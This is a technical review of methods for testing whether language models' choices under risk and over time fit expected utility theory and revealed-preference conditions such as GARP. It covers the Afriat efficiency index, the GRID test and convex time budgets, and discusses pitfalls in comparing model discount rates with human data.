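Experimenters should correct for position bias before applying the strong test, because the bias pushes answers towards one label instead of adding symmetric noise. If the riskier option always has the label that the model favours, and this lowers the log-odds of choosing the safer option by 0.5, shares of 80% and 59% for the safer option become 71% and 46%. A model that follows expected utility theory then fails the test. Such a model can also fail because there are too few repeats. With a true share of 59%, the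 safer option gets fewer than half the answers about 16% of the time in 20 repeats, but only about 3% of the time in 100.

### Lottery utilities in language models

Mazeika and colleagues tested expected utility theory without Allais's questions, by asking models to choose between pairs of options. The options included outcomes, such as receiving money or a pet parrot, and lotteries, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of $0. They fitted a utility to every option from how often the model chose it, then compared each lottery's fitted utility with the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities. If $0 has a utility of 0 and $100 has a utility of 1, the lottery's utility should be 0.5, and a fitted value of 0.6 would be a gap of 0.1. The average gap was smaller in models that scored higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

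Mazeika and colleagues found evidence that more capable models come closer to expected utility theory, but the result depends on how they scaled the utilities. The test requires the distances between options, which a ranking alone does not determine. They infer these distances from how often a model's answers vary, so the method has the least information when a model always gives the same answer. Averaging over many lotteries can also hide a distortion near certainty, which the common-ratio test is designed to detect. Andrews reports that later stress tests by Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar found substantial incoherence, and he considers the strength of Mazeika and colleagues' finding contested.

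Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, tested one small model from 2024, Gemma-2-9B, across the whole probability triangle. The gambles paid $0, $50 or $100. In each of 3,000 questions, the model chose between the gamble it had picked last time and a new random one. The chosen gambles came to concentrate in the parts of the triangle that the model preferred. If its choices follow the logit formula, lines along which the density of chosen gambles is equal are its indifference curves.

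The resulting map resembled neither the straight, parallel lines of expected utility theory nor the fan of prospect theory. The mismatch is stronger evidence against expected utility theory, which predicts straight, parallel lines for every utility function. Zhu and colleagues drew prospect theory's curves for only one set of parameters, and other parameters would give different curves. They also compared the smoothed maps only by eye. When they asked the same model how much it would pay for each gamble, they got a much coarser map, so the shape depends partly on the method. They used the choice between $3,000 and an 80% chance of $4,000 to test whether they could steer the model's choices, but they did not pair it with the scaled-down version.

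### Scoring choices when nobody states the odds

Outside an experiment, an agent usually has to judge the probabilities itself. Subjective expected utility theory therefore weights each outcome's utility by the probability the agent assigns to it. Several recent papers use the theory to compute a score.

Helzner's score, α, measures how strongly choices respond to subjective expected utility. A chooser with an α of 0 picks at random, and one with a very high α nearly always takes the option with the highest subjective expected utility. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet first wrote assessments of insurance claims or gambles on urns, then chose from menus of two to four options. Helzner converted the assessments into numbers and estimated beliefs, utilities and α together from 300 choices at each of five temperatures. The table gives the change in α for each one-point rise in temperature, with 90%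 intervals.

| Model | Insurance claims | Urn gambles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −24.6 (−52.4 to −6.7) | −38.4 (−72.1 to −10.0) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −2.9 (−42.9 to 30.8) | −15.0 (−52.2 to 19.6) |

GPT-4o's choices became less sensitive to expected utility as the temperature rose. On the urn gambles, its sensitivity parameter α fell from 110 at a temperature of 0 to 52 at 1.5. Claude showed no clear pattern, but the insurance experiment used to test it could reliably detect only a slope of about −36 or steeper, so it would probably have missed an effect as large as GPT-4o's. Helzner warns against using α to rank models by rationality and supports comparing α values only within the same design.

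A high α is also weak evidence for expected utility theory itself. Helzner used 32 numerical features to describe only 30 claims or gambles, so the fitted beliefs can take almost any pattern across them. Nearly any stable ranking of the items could look like expected utility maximization. As Helzner acknowledges, a chooser who dislikes unknown odds could get a high α with pessimistic beliefs.

Andrews proposes stricter scores, though he runs no new experiments on models. The first score applies to stated probabilities. If a model assigns a 60% probability to rain tomorrow and also 60% to no rain, someone can sell it a bet on each at those odds and profit whatever the weather. The penalty is the guaranteed profit per dollar staked, which is 10 cents here, or 0.1. It is zero only if the stated probabilities are coherent. The second score uses the efficiency index for choices under a budget.

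The third score checks beliefs and risk attitude together. Suppose a model can buy tickets that pay $1 if it rains and others that pay $1 if it stays dry:

| | Price of rain ticket | Price of dry ticket | Rain tickets bought | Dry tickets bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | $0.60 | $0.40 | 10 | 8 |
| Round 2 | $0.50 | $0.50 | 20 | 30 |

Some utility function over bundles of tickets can explain both purchases, so they satisfy GARP. But a risk-averse expected utility maximizer would buy more rain tickets than dry tickets in round 1, when rain tickets cost more, only if it thought rain more likely than not, and would buy more dry tickets in round 2 only if it thought rain less likely than not. Andrews's score measures how much the larger payoffs in such comparisons must shrink for the contradiction to disappear. Here they must shrink by 20%, so the penalty is 0.2.

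If a model's penalty is zero, no further test of the same answers can show that it departs from the standard. However, the standard rules out risk seeking, which expected utility theory permits. Andrews also stresses that a coherent model could have terrible beliefs and goals.

In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models for the probability that a patient had a condition and, separately, whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. From the answers, they estimated how heavily each model weighed a missed illness and a deferral relative to a false alarm. If a missed illness is four times as bad as a false alarm and a deferral is half as bad as one, the best policy is to diagnose above a probability of 50%, rule out below 12.5% and defer in between. Their score is the percentage of decisions that match the best policy for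 a given set of weights.

| Model | Costs the model reported | Costs fitted to its decisions | Fitted costs, own probability in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 82% | 87% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 75% | 100% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 61% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 73% | 95% |

The penalties that the models said they attached to errors and deferral predicted their decisions poorly. Fitted penalties predicted them much better, though in some settings the models deferred almost every time. A very small penalty for deferring explains that behaviour perfectly, even if the model never weighed one error against another.

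Expected utility theory also treats beliefs and values as separate inputs. Giving a model accurate probabilities should therefore improve its decisions by an amount researchers can calculate from its fitted costs. In the experiment, the predicted and actual improvements had a weak negative correlation (−0.26). Putting a probability in the prompt also changed the fitted costs, making the models act as if deferral were more costly. Costs estimated from one prompt may therefore not apply to another, even when they explain nearly every decision made under the first.

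### Preference or arithmetic

Always choosing the option with the higher expected value satisfies all four axioms, because it is expected utility theory with a linear utility function. Reasoning models often come close to this rule even without instructions to maximize money. Tak and colleagues had Qwen3-4B choose between sure sums of $10 to $100 and gambles whose expected value was up to 15% higher or lower. With reasoning, the model's choices switched sharply at the point where the two values were equal. Models without reasoning often responded only weakly to the difference in expected value.

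For such a model, a high axiom score shows that it calculates expected values correctly and picks the larger one. Economists would call this a preference, but it may not extend to choices without numbers to multiply. When Tak and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B to price objects such as mugs and notebooks, it would pay $7.89 on average to buy one but accept $5.17 to sell it, so a trader could profit repeatedly by selling it a mug and buying it back.

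The model also strongly preferred an urn with equal numbers of red and black balls to one with an unknown mix. Tak and colleagues describe this as ambiguity aversion, a dislike of unknown odds that subjective expected utility theory rules out. But only red wins in the sample question, so the model could instead be assigning red a probability below one half in the unknown urn. Asking again with black as the winning colour would distinguish the two explanations, because a model that assigned red that probability would then prefer the unknown urn.

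Raising the sure sum in the common-ratio test from $3,000 to $3,200 would also help to separate a model's preferences from its arithmetic. Both options in the first pair would then have an expected value of $3,200, and both in the scaled-down pair would have an expected value of $800, so the model could not choose by comparing expected values. A model that takes the safer option in both pairs is risk averse in a way that expected utility theory allows. A model that takes the safer option only when the sum is certain shows the Allais pattern.

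Mazeika and colleagues also tested models without stating the probabilities, so the models couldn't simply multiply them. They compared a model's utility for a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election with the average of its utilities for individual Democratic candidates winning, weighted by their chances. The gap was again smaller in more capable models, with a correlation of −0.68 between the gap and the MMLU score. But if a model values all the Democratic candidates about equally, the average will be close to its utility for a Democrat winning whatever their chances, so this example doesn't require the model to weigh probabilities.

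Stable choices also don't guarantee that the fitted utilities will predict other behaviour. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), one ranking per topic, such as animals or public policy, predicted 94% of the held-out choices of seven recent models. But the paper reports a gap between these utilities and the models' behaviour in later experiments. Mazeika and colleagues found a partial link for earlier models. When asked open-ended questions, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

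### Familiar questions

Many textbooks include Allais's questions and their relatives, usually with the human answers and an explanation of why those answers violate expected utility theory. A model that recognizes the $3,000 question could draw on either. Its consistency score could therefore rise if the prompt calls for a rational answer, or fall if the prompt calls for a human one.

Researchers have worried from the start that language models may have seen famous problems in training. *Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?* (2023) avoided these problems when testing GPT-3.5, partly because developers might have trained the model on how to answer them. Ross and colleagues changed the prompts from the original studies but still could not rule out memorization.

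One solution is to write new scenarios. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) created its own, with three options instead of the usual two, and also tested a purely mathematical version. Another solution is to change the structure of a familiar problem. *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (2026) does this with the St. Petersburg game, a gamble with an infinite expected value for which people will pay only a modest sum. A model could easily have learned to bid modestly, so it is more informative to test whether its bids change sensibly when the rules change.

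*Mimicry without understanding* (2026) uses invented currencies, which make memorized answers less useful and prevent models from calculating an expected value. ChatGPT and Qwen models chose between a lottery that paid 10 "Tenits" or 10 "Tanas" with equal probability and a sure amount of one currency. Expected utility theory restricts the answers even though nobody knows what either currency is worth. The lottery's utility is the average of the utilities of 10 Tenits and 10 Tanas, so it cannot be lower than both. A model therefore violates the theory, at any exchange rate, if it strictly prefers a sure 10 Tenits to the lottery and also strictly prefers a sure 10 Tanas to the lottery.

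## Scoring consistency in choices under a budget

Asking a model to divide a sum of money between two assets shows how much of one it would give up to get more of the other, while a choice between two lotteries shows only which one it takes. In the usual design for risk, asset A pays out if a coin lands heads and asset B pays out if it lands tails. A chooser who buys equal amounts gets the same payout either way, while one who buys more of A is betting on heads. In the design for time preference, the chooser buys dollars paid today and dollars paid on a later date. The experimenter changes the prices each round, typically for 25 rounds, then checks whether a single utility function could explain all the purchases. Unlike the estimates of γ in earlier sections, this check doesn't require a formula for utility.

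### Revealed preference and the efficiency index

If a chooser buys bundle X when bundle Y would have cost no more, economists say that X is revealed preferred to Y. The preference is strict if Y would have cost less, because the chooser could have bought Y and spent the change on more of both assets. If X is revealed preferred to Y and Y to Z, the chooser also counts as preferring X to Z. GARP requires that if X is revealed preferred to Y, directly or through a chain of such preferences, the chooser never buys Y when X would have cost less.

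Suppose a chooser has $12 to spend in each of two rounds:

| | Price of A | Price of B | Bundle bought | Cost of the other round's bundle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | $1 | $2 | 2 of A, 5 of B | $9 |
| Round 2 | $2 | $1 | 5 of A, 2 of B | $9 |

The chooser turned down the second bundle in round 1 and the first bundle in round 2, even though the rejected bundle cost only $9 each time. Each bundle is therefore strictly revealed preferred to the other, which violates GARP. The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that purchases satisfy GARP exactly when some continuous, increasing and concave utility function could explain them, so no such function can explain these two purchases.

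Afriat's efficiency index measures how serious the contradiction is. For a given fraction e, the chosen bundle counts as revealed preferred to another only if the other would have cost no more than e times the money spent. Lowering e removes revealed preferences, and the index is the highest e at which the remaining ones satisfy GARP. In the example, GARP fails at any e above 0.75. At 0.75 the reduced budget is $9, the cost of the other bundle, so neither preference is strict, the contradiction disappears, and the index is 0.75.

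Many papers would report that this chooser wasted 25% of its money. That is right here in the sense that buying each bundle in the other round would have cost $18 instead of $24. *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index* (Echenique, 2021) shows that the waste implied by the index can differ from what such a swap would save. In one example, a chooser spends $1 in each of two rounds, and the bundle it passes up would have cost $0.80 in one round and $0.50 in the other. The index is 0.8 because cutting the budgets by 20% removes one of the two conflicting preferences, but swapping the purchases would save 35%.

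The index can also fail to show how often a chooser is inconsistent. Echenique compares someone who follows one set of tastes in nine rounds out of ten with someone who switches between two sets every round, and both score 0.8. A model that gives one stray answer can therefore score as badly as one with no stable preference. The Houtman-Maks index would distinguish the two choosers because it is based on how many choices the experimenter must drop to restore consistency, which is one for the first chooser and five for the second.

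### GPT-3.5 in four domains

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, were the first to score a language model this way. They told GPT-3.5-Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, to act as a human decision maker and gave it 100 points to divide in each round. In the risk task, it divided the points between two assets, only one of which would pay, with equal odds. In the other three tasks, it divided them between today and a month later, between itself and a stranger, or between meat and tomatoes. Each point bought a randomly varied amount of each item, from 0.1 to 1 unit, usually dollars. They ran each task 100 times at a temperature of 0, with 25 rounds per run.

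For comparison, 347 people from a representative US sample did the same tasks in July 2023. The researchers randomly assigned them to the original version or to one of two variations. The first variation stated prices the other way round, so "1 point returns 0.8 dollars" became "1.25 points return 1 dollar". The second had people choose from a list of 11 options instead of dividing the budget freely. The table gives average efficiency scores.

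| Task | People, original | GPT-3.5, original | GPT-3.5, prices reversed | GPT-3.5, 11 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Time | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Sharing | 0.967 | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Food | 0.963 | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

In the original version, 95 of GPT-3.5's 100 runs satisfied GARP perfectly for risk and 89 did for time, compared with about 61% and 79% of people. Reversing the prices lowered the model's score by about 0.15 on average and people's by only about 0.03, although the budgets were the same. A fall of 0.15 is large for this measure, because simulated choosers who divided the points at random still averaged about 0.72. With reversed prices, the model's score for sharing was slightly below that random average.

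Chen and colleagues then estimated preferences from the original version, excluding any run or person with a score below 0.95. They used the constant-relative-risk-aversion function from earlier sections for risk and time, and a closely related one for sharing and food. In the table, the weight is the share of total weight the chooser puts on the named item, and γ measures the curvature of utility.

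| Task | Weight on | People: weight | People: γ | GPT-3.5: weight | GPT-3.5: γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | Better outcome | 0.618 | 0.67 | 0.508 | 0.51 |
| Time | Today | 0.513 | 0.02 | 0.504 | 0.53 |
| Sharing | Oneself | 0.735 | 0.67 | 0.512 | 0.48 |
| Food | Meat | 0.583 | 0.61 | 0.501 | 0.51 |

An expected utility maximiser facing equal odds would have a weight of 0.5 in the risk task, so GPT-3.5 was closer to the theory than people were. It was also slightly less risk averse. The model's estimates are nearly the same in all four tasks, whereas those for people vary widely, as one would expect if people think differently about different kinds of choices.

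### Fixed rules that pass perfectly

A simple rule of dividing the points in proportion to the returns would produce the model's estimates, because a chooser with a weight of 0.5 and a γ of 0.5 divides them this way. If one item returns 0.8 per point and the other 0.2, the chooser puts 80 points on the first and 20 on the second. GPT-3.5 gave this answer when the researchers asked whether it would share with a stranger at those returns. It said it wanted to maximise its own return, but it would have had to keep all 100 points to do so. The estimates may therefore reflect this one rule instead of four separate preferences.

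GARP cannot detect such a habit. Dividing points in proportion to returns passes perfectly because it maximises the sum of the square roots of the two quantities, and always putting 50 points on each item passes because it maximises their product. Chen and colleagues worried that the model might be repeating a few allocations, so they also checked whether it bought less of an item when its relative price rose. It did, with an average correlation of −0.984 for risk. But the 50-50 rule would score −1, since 50 points buy less of an item when its price is higher.

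This also casts doubt on their explanation for the fall in scores with reversed prices. They suggest that the model defaulted to a "50-50 split" because the phrase is common in text about dividing things. If it had always done so, its score would have been 1. It must have used different rules in different rounds, or applied one rule erratically. Reversed prices do make the proportional rule harder to apply, because the larger number now belongs to the worse deal. In one sample answer, the model put 60 points on the later date, where a dollar cost 5 points, and 40 on today, where a dollar cost 1.25. This gave it $32 today and $12 in a month, when it could have had $80 today.

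Using a rule would also explain why the model's answers varied so little. The standard deviation of γ in the risk task was 0.07 across the model's runs and 4.4 across people. The temperature of 0 explains only a small part of this difference, because the model's standard deviation was still only 0.11 at a temperature of 1. Chen and colleagues also built artificial choosers by combining answers from different runs or different people. Those built from people's answers violated GARP 95% of the time, compared with 8% for those built from GPT-3.5's. A hundred runs of the model were therefore much more like one person answering repeatedly than like a sample of a hundred people.

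### Scores for later models

In the 2025 tests by Wang and colleagues, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored 1.000 for risk and at least 0.994 for sharing. Human averages in comparable experiments range from 0.88 to 0.98 for risk and from 0.86 to 0.97 for sharing. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 did about as well when given a list of options, unlike GPT-3.5. The small Qwen model's score fell as the stakes rose. This is odd because multiplying every payoff by the same amount leaves the problem essentially unchanged.

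Personas had no effect on these scores. But Andrews reports that GPT became substantially less consistent with GARP when Wen (2025), in *Economic Rationality under Specialization*, gave it expert roles such as economist or biotechnology specialist. Differences in prompts and models may explain the conflicting results. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that results from these tests depend on the prompt, the model, its version and the domain.

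Once several models score 1.000, we can no longer use the test to rank them. Frontier models of 2026 are far more capable than GPT-4o, so we would probably learn little from repeating the same 25 rounds on them, unless the prompt made the budgets harder to recognise or the prices harder to compare.

### Budgets that random choice would fail

A perfect score means little if almost anyone would get it, so the two-round example above is a weak test. A chooser fails only by spending more than two thirds of the money on the more expensive asset in both rounds. Someone who picks a point on each budget line at random passes 89% of the time. If the experimenter changes only the income and keeps the prices fixed, nobody who spends the whole budget can fail.

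The standard check, which Bronars proposed in 1987, is to simulate many random choosers on the same budgets and count how many violate GARP. With the 25 budgets that Chen and colleagues used, 99.9% of the random choosers violated it. Their design could therefore easily distinguish GPT-3.5 from a random chooser, though not from one that follows a fixed rule.

More rounds make the test harder to pass because each new purchase can conflict with any earlier one. More assets let the test detect preferences that form a cycle only across three or more bundles. Chen and colleagues' test could not do this because it used two goods, and they note that with two goods, checking pairs of choices is as strict as checking longer chains. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) tests people over 50 rounds with three assets. Andrews argues that designs like this suit language models well because models can answer thousands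 of budget questions cheaply.

He also warns that the efficiency index can equal 1 even though GARP fails, if one bundle costs exactly as much as the budget spent on another. Drawing the prices at random from a continuous range makes such ties almost impossible, provided that the model spends its whole budget and each answer depends only on that round's prices and income. The last condition is a reason to use separate sessions rather than a running conversation.

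### A stricter test for expected utility

Purchases that pass GARP fit some utility function over bundles, but not necessarily an expected utility function. In round 1 of the example, with each asset having a 50% chance of paying, the chooser spent $12 on equal chances of $2 and $5. Buying 5 of A and 2 of B would have given the same chances of the same prizes for $9, so no expected utility maximiser who prefers more money to less would have made this purchase. Taken alone, it still passes GARP, because a single purchase can never violate it.

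In 2020, the economists Matthew Polisson, John Quah and Ludovic Renou published a test that can detect this, called GRID. It first lists every payout that appears in the data, plus zero. For round 1 these are $0, $2 and $5. It then forms every bundle that combines two of these payouts, nine in all, and looks for utilities for the three amounts that meet the following conditions:

- A larger amount has a higher utility.
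- The bundle bought has at least as high an expected utility as any other bundle on the grid that the chooser could afford.
- It has a strictly higher expected utility than any bundle that would have left money over.

In round 1, the bundle of 5 and 2 would have left $3 unspent, but it has the same expected utility as the bundle bought, whatever the three utilities are, so the last condition fails. Polisson, Quah and Renou proved that checking this finite grid is enough, because if suitable utilities exist for the listed amounts, a utility function for all amounts also exists.

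Shrinking the budgets, as before, gives an efficiency index for expected utility. For round 1 alone, this index is 0.75, although the ordinary index is 1. *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* (2024) argues that the index keeps its meaning for narrower classes of utility function, such as expected utility. The GRID test can allow for risk seeking, unlike the joint score for beliefs and risk attitude that Andrews proposes. Researchers can also replace expected utility with another theory and see how much the score improves.

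This test complements the common-ratio questions in the previous section because it can detect violations across many purchases instead of in one suspicious pair. As of August 2026, Andrews had found no revealed-preference tests of subjective expected utility on data from language models. To test choices with known odds, researchers could start by rescoring the purchases that Chen and colleagues and Wang and colleagues have already collected.

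### Budgets over two dates

The curvature of utility can distort a discount rate estimated from sooner-or-later choices. In 2012 James Andreoni and Charles Sprenger introduced convex time budgets to estimate the curvature and the discount rate together. The chooser divides a budget between two dates instead of choosing one of them. With the utility function used above, the best division satisfies

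ln(x_today / x_later) = −(1/γ) × [ln(p_today / p_later) + ln D]

Here x is the money bought for each date, p is its price, and D is the discount factor applied to utility over the delay. The equation describes a straight line whose slope measures how strongly purchases respond to prices, which gives γ. Once γ is known, the intercept gives D.

Without noise, two budgets are enough to find γ and D. Suppose that when a dollar costs the same on both dates, someone with $41 buys $25 for today and $16 for a year from now. When today's dollars cost twice as much, the same person with $114 buys $25 for today and $64 for next year. Doubling the relative price of today's dollars divided the ratio of today's money to next year's by four. Since 4 is 2², 1/γ is 2 and γ is 0.5. At equal prices, the ratio of 25 to 16 must equal (1/D)², so D is 0.8, a discount rate of 25%.

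The method works poorly if the chooser puts everything on one date, because such answers show only whether the return on offer was above or below the one the chooser requires, as in an ordinary sooner-or-later question. People in the experiment by Chen and colleagues nearly did this, which is why their γ for time was only 0.02. The standard error of their weight on today was 2.85, although the weight can only lie between 0 and 1. Chen and colleagues call GPT-3.5 more patient than people. The difference was significant when they estimated a weight for each person and each run and compared the averages, but not when they pooled the answers.

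The model's own discount rate is also very uncertain. Its weight of 0.504 on today implies a D of 0.984 for one month, or an annual discount rate of about 21%. The standard error of the weight is only 0.003, but compounding over twelve months magnifies the error, so the 95% confidence interval for the annual rate runs from about −9% to 61%. A delay of a year or more would give a much more precise estimate.

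### Learning a customer's preferences

An adviser also needs to work out what its client prefers. In *Can an LLM Learn Preferences from Choice Data?*, Kim, Kovach and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can do this, using simulated customers whose preferences they had set. They showed GPT-5, a Gemini model and a Claude model up to 125 of a customer's past purchases of two assets with equal odds of paying out, then asked each model to recommend purchases for 25 new budgets. Unlike the earlier GPT models, GPT-5 could keep to a budget at stated prices, so the researchers did not need to convert the task into points.

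Each customer had a γ between 0.2 and 0.95 and a weight on the better outcome between 0.34 and 0.91. A weight below 0.5 represents disappointment aversion, or extra sensitivity to the worse outcome. All these customers satisfy GARP, but only those with a weight of exactly 0.5 maximise expected utility. Kim and colleagues estimated the same two numbers from a model's recommendations to see what the model had learned.

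Without any past purchases, GPT-5 recommended whatever maximised the expected return. Given a single purchase, it sometimes copied the pattern too literally and advised putting nearly the whole budget into the more expensive asset. After five purchases, its advice for a fairly typical customer was within 5% of the best allocation on average, and 125 purchases did not improve it further. Longer histories helped it estimate γ for the more risk-averse customers, but its estimates of disappointment aversion mostly remained wrong. For the typical customer, they stayed near zero, as if the customer followed expected utility theory. Gemini improved mainly for customers with strong disappointment aversion, and Claude learned both parameters across most of the range.

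Kim and colleagues conclude that GPT-5's ability to learn preferences is limited, but this result comes partly from their main measure, which divides the error after 125 purchases by the error after five. A model that learns nearly everything from the first five purchases therefore looks as if it has learned nothing. The typical customer's weight on the better outcome was 0.476, so treating it as 0.5 would do that customer very little harm. The same mistake would matter more for someone with strong disappointment aversion who is choosing insurance.

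Three standard machine-learning methods kept improving with longer histories for nearly all the customers, so the purchases contained enough information. A firm that already has a client's trading history might therefore do better to estimate the client's preferences with conventional software and give the result to the language model. Training may also help. *GARP-EFM* (2026) fine-tuned a forecasting model on artificial purchases that satisfied GARP, and Andrews reports that this substantially improved its predictions of consumers' choices.

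The simulated customers never made a mistake, but about 39% of the people in Chen and colleagues' risk task violated GARP at least once. An adviser with real clients would also have to decide which of the clients' past choices were errors.

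## Comparing a model's answers with human data

Papers that measure how patient or cautious a model is usually compare the result with a human figure. Goli and Singh, for example, compared GPT-4's discount rate of about 119% for dollars with the 4% to 30% found in human studies. Even when two such figures are both correct, they may not be comparable if the experimenters assumed different utility functions, asked about different sums or treated inconsistent answers differently.

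### Correcting for the curvature of utility

A respondent who is indifferent between $100 now and $120 in a year has a discount rate of 20% if every dollar is worth the same to them. If each extra dollar is worth less than the one before, part of the extra $20 makes up for that, and the discount rate is lower. With square-root utility, $100 is worth 10 and $120 is worth 10.95. The year's delay then multiplies the value by 10/10.95, or 0.913, which is a discount rate of 9.5%.

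For the constant-relative-risk-aversion function with γ between 0 and 1, the correction is

1 + r = (later amount / sooner amount)^((1−γ)/t)

where t is the delay in years. Cohen and colleagues give an equivalent formula in logarithms. For the choice between $100 and $120, it produces these rates:

| γ | Discount rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 0.25 | 14.7% |
| 0.5 | 9.5% |
| 0.75 | 4.7% |

In *Eliciting Risk and Time Preferences*, Andersen, Harrison and colleagues (2008) gave Danish adults price lists for both dated payments and lotteries. They estimated risk aversion and the discount rate together, and found an average rate of about 10%. Harrison, Lau and Williams (2002) had found 28% among similar Danish adults, but they assumed linear utility. The two studies had different participants, so the curvature of utility may not explain the whole difference, but by the formula above a γ of about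 0.6 would be enough to do so.

Neither Goli and Singh nor Fish and colleagues made this correction for models. If GPT-4 had a γ of 0.5, its discount rate of 119% would fall to 48%, which is still above the human range but much less extreme. The human rate of 10% includes the correction, so it is the wrong benchmark for a model's uncorrected rate.

Correcting both the model's and the people's discount rates can also mislead. Several recent models are close to risk neutral when they choose between lotteries, so the correction would leave their discount rates almost unchanged. Suppose such a model and a group of people with a γ of 0.5 are all indifferent between $100 now and $120 in a year. The corrected rates are 20% for the model and 9.5% for the people, so a paper could report that the model is twice as impatient even though they would make the same choices. It is therefore worth publishing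 both the corrected rates and the returns that the model and the people demanded.

The size of the correction also depends on what else the chooser spends. The formula treats each payment as the only money available that day. For someone with square-root utility, the rate is 16.7% if they will spend another $100 on each of the two days, and 19.4% if they will spend another $1,000. Andersen and colleagues assumed a fixed amount of other spending for their Danish participants. A language model doesn't spend anything, so any figure the researcher chooses for it is a convention.

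### The range of human rates

The studies that Cohen and colleagues review used different people and different kinds of choice, and their estimates of the human discount rate range from about 5% a year to several hundred per cent. There is therefore no single human rate to compare a model with. The yearly figures for the shorter periods in this table come from compounding.

| People | Choice | Discount rate |
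|---|---|---|
| Danish adults, 2002 | Dated payments | 28% |
| Danish adults, 2014 | Dated payments, corrected for curvature | about 9% |
| Low- and middle-income people, 2010 | Dated payments | 16% a month, or about 490% a year |
| People in rural India, 2012 | Dated payments, corrected for curvature | 22% in three months, or about 120% a year |
| Households, 2002 | Spending and saving over a lifetime | 5% |
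| Buyers of air conditioners, 1979 | Purchase price against running costs | about 20% |
| Workers, 1989 | Jobs with different risks of death | 11% |

GPT-5's discount rate of about 5% makes it as patient as people in the study of lifetime spending, nearly twice as patient as the Danish adults of 2014, and far more patient than the low- and middle-income sample. An author could therefore cite a respectable study to call it either "human-like" or "superhumanly patient".

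How patient people appear depends partly on the questions they are asked. People demand a higher rate of return on small sums than on large ones, and a higher yearly return for short delays than for long ones. A model that chose between $20 now and $25 in a month would therefore probably look impatient beside people who had chosen between thousands of dollars over several years. Price lists produced higher rates than two methods in which people stated the amount themselves. People are also more patient when the question gives a calendar date instead of the length of the delay, and when it describes the choice as speeding up a payment instead of delaying one.

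Even dividing the delay into parts can change people's answers. In three experiments by Daniel Read, people required a total return 40% higher when he asked about each part separately than when he asked about the whole period. Researchers who ask a model about three consecutive four-month waits could therefore find that its answers differ from those of people who were asked about a full year, even if the model imitates people perfectly.

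Human benchmarks also go out of date. Krupka and Stephens examined choices by 1,194 people and found that the return they required for waiting rose by 35 percentage points between 1972 and 1974. Krupka and Stephens attribute the rise to inflation and household finances, which seems more likely than a change in how patient people were. Ross and colleagues compared their models with human experiments published in 1991 and 1992, when interest rates and the value of $1,000 were different.

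An average may describe few of the people in the sample. Falk, Becker and colleagues (2015), in *The Nature and Predictive Power of Preferences*, surveyed 80,000 people in 76 countries and found that preferences varied more between individuals in a country than between countries. In a large Swedish study, most 13-year-olds preferred $1,300 in five years to about $130 now, a return of 58% a year, but 13% preferred the smaller sum now.

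The best remedy is to put the same questions to people at about the same time, as Chen and colleagues did with their US sample. If that costs too much, the researcher can look for a human study with similar amounts, delays and question format, and report the range of human results instead of one convenient average.

### Payment and waiting

Economists usually pay participants according to at least one of their choices, so a careless or boastful answer can leave them with an outcome they don't want. A language model receives no money and does not live through the delay, so the natural comparison is with answers from people whose choices were also hypothetical.

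In choices over time, people seem to choose about the same way whether the money is real or hypothetical. Cohen and colleagues reviewed experiments that compared the two and found little evidence of a systematic difference. In one, discount rates for real and hypothetical payments had a correlation of 0.92. But most of these experiments had only 20 to 40 participants, and one had six, so they could easily have missed a moderate effect. The best evidence is a study of 449 people in rural Uganda, which found no significant effect of real incentives for six goods.

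Payment matters more for risk than for time preference. A 1999 review by Camerer and Hogarth found that real incentives tend to make people more risk averse, and Holt and Laury found that people became more cautious at high stakes only when the money was real. A model that takes more risks than paid participants might therefore be similar to unpaid participants who answered the same questions. Incentives also tend to make people's answers less variable, so a comparison of choice noise needs unpaid participants too.

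Matching the payment does not remove every difference between people and the model. When people answer a hypothetical question about waiting, they can draw on past experience of being short of money or of not getting paid. They may also doubt that the experimenter will pay, so those who trust the experimenter more will look more patient. Researchers could tell both people and the model that payment is certain, but this would reduce the problem only if both accepted it.

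People don't always experience the delay in a money experiment either. In a study by Reuben, Sapienza and Zingales, more than half of the participants who chose an immediate cheque over a larger one two weeks later then waited more than two weeks to cash it. Present bias is stronger when people are choosing something they will experience at a definite time. One experiment estimated β at 0.97 for money and 0.90 for unpleasant work. Unpleasant work has no obvious equivalent for a language model, so the comparison has to use money, where people's present bias is weaker.

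### One model is not a population

Suppose 60% of a thousand people take $100 now instead of $120 in a year, and a model also takes the $100 in 60% of a thousand separate sessions. Both shares have a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. For people, it measures how much the share would vary if the experimenter recruited another thousand, while the model's standard error covers only repeated answers by the same model to the same prompt and isn't evidence about any wider group.

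The identical shares may also have different causes. Perhaps 600 of the people would always take the money now and 400 would always wait. Asking everyone twice would reveal this, because each person would repeat their answer, while the model, drawing a fresh answer each time, would give the same answer twice in only 52% of pairs. Real people are fairly consistent, though not perfectly so. Cohen and colleagues report correlations of 0.6 to 0.8 between discount rates measured five weeks to a year apart. Another study found a correlation of only 0.44 between people's switching points measured a year apart.

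A common mistake is to treat each of a model's answers as a separate participant and run a significance test against a human sample. With enough queries, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. Chen and colleagues' hundred runs of GPT-3.5 resembled one person answering repeatedly, so the very small standard errors show how precisely the researchers estimated that one model's behavior.

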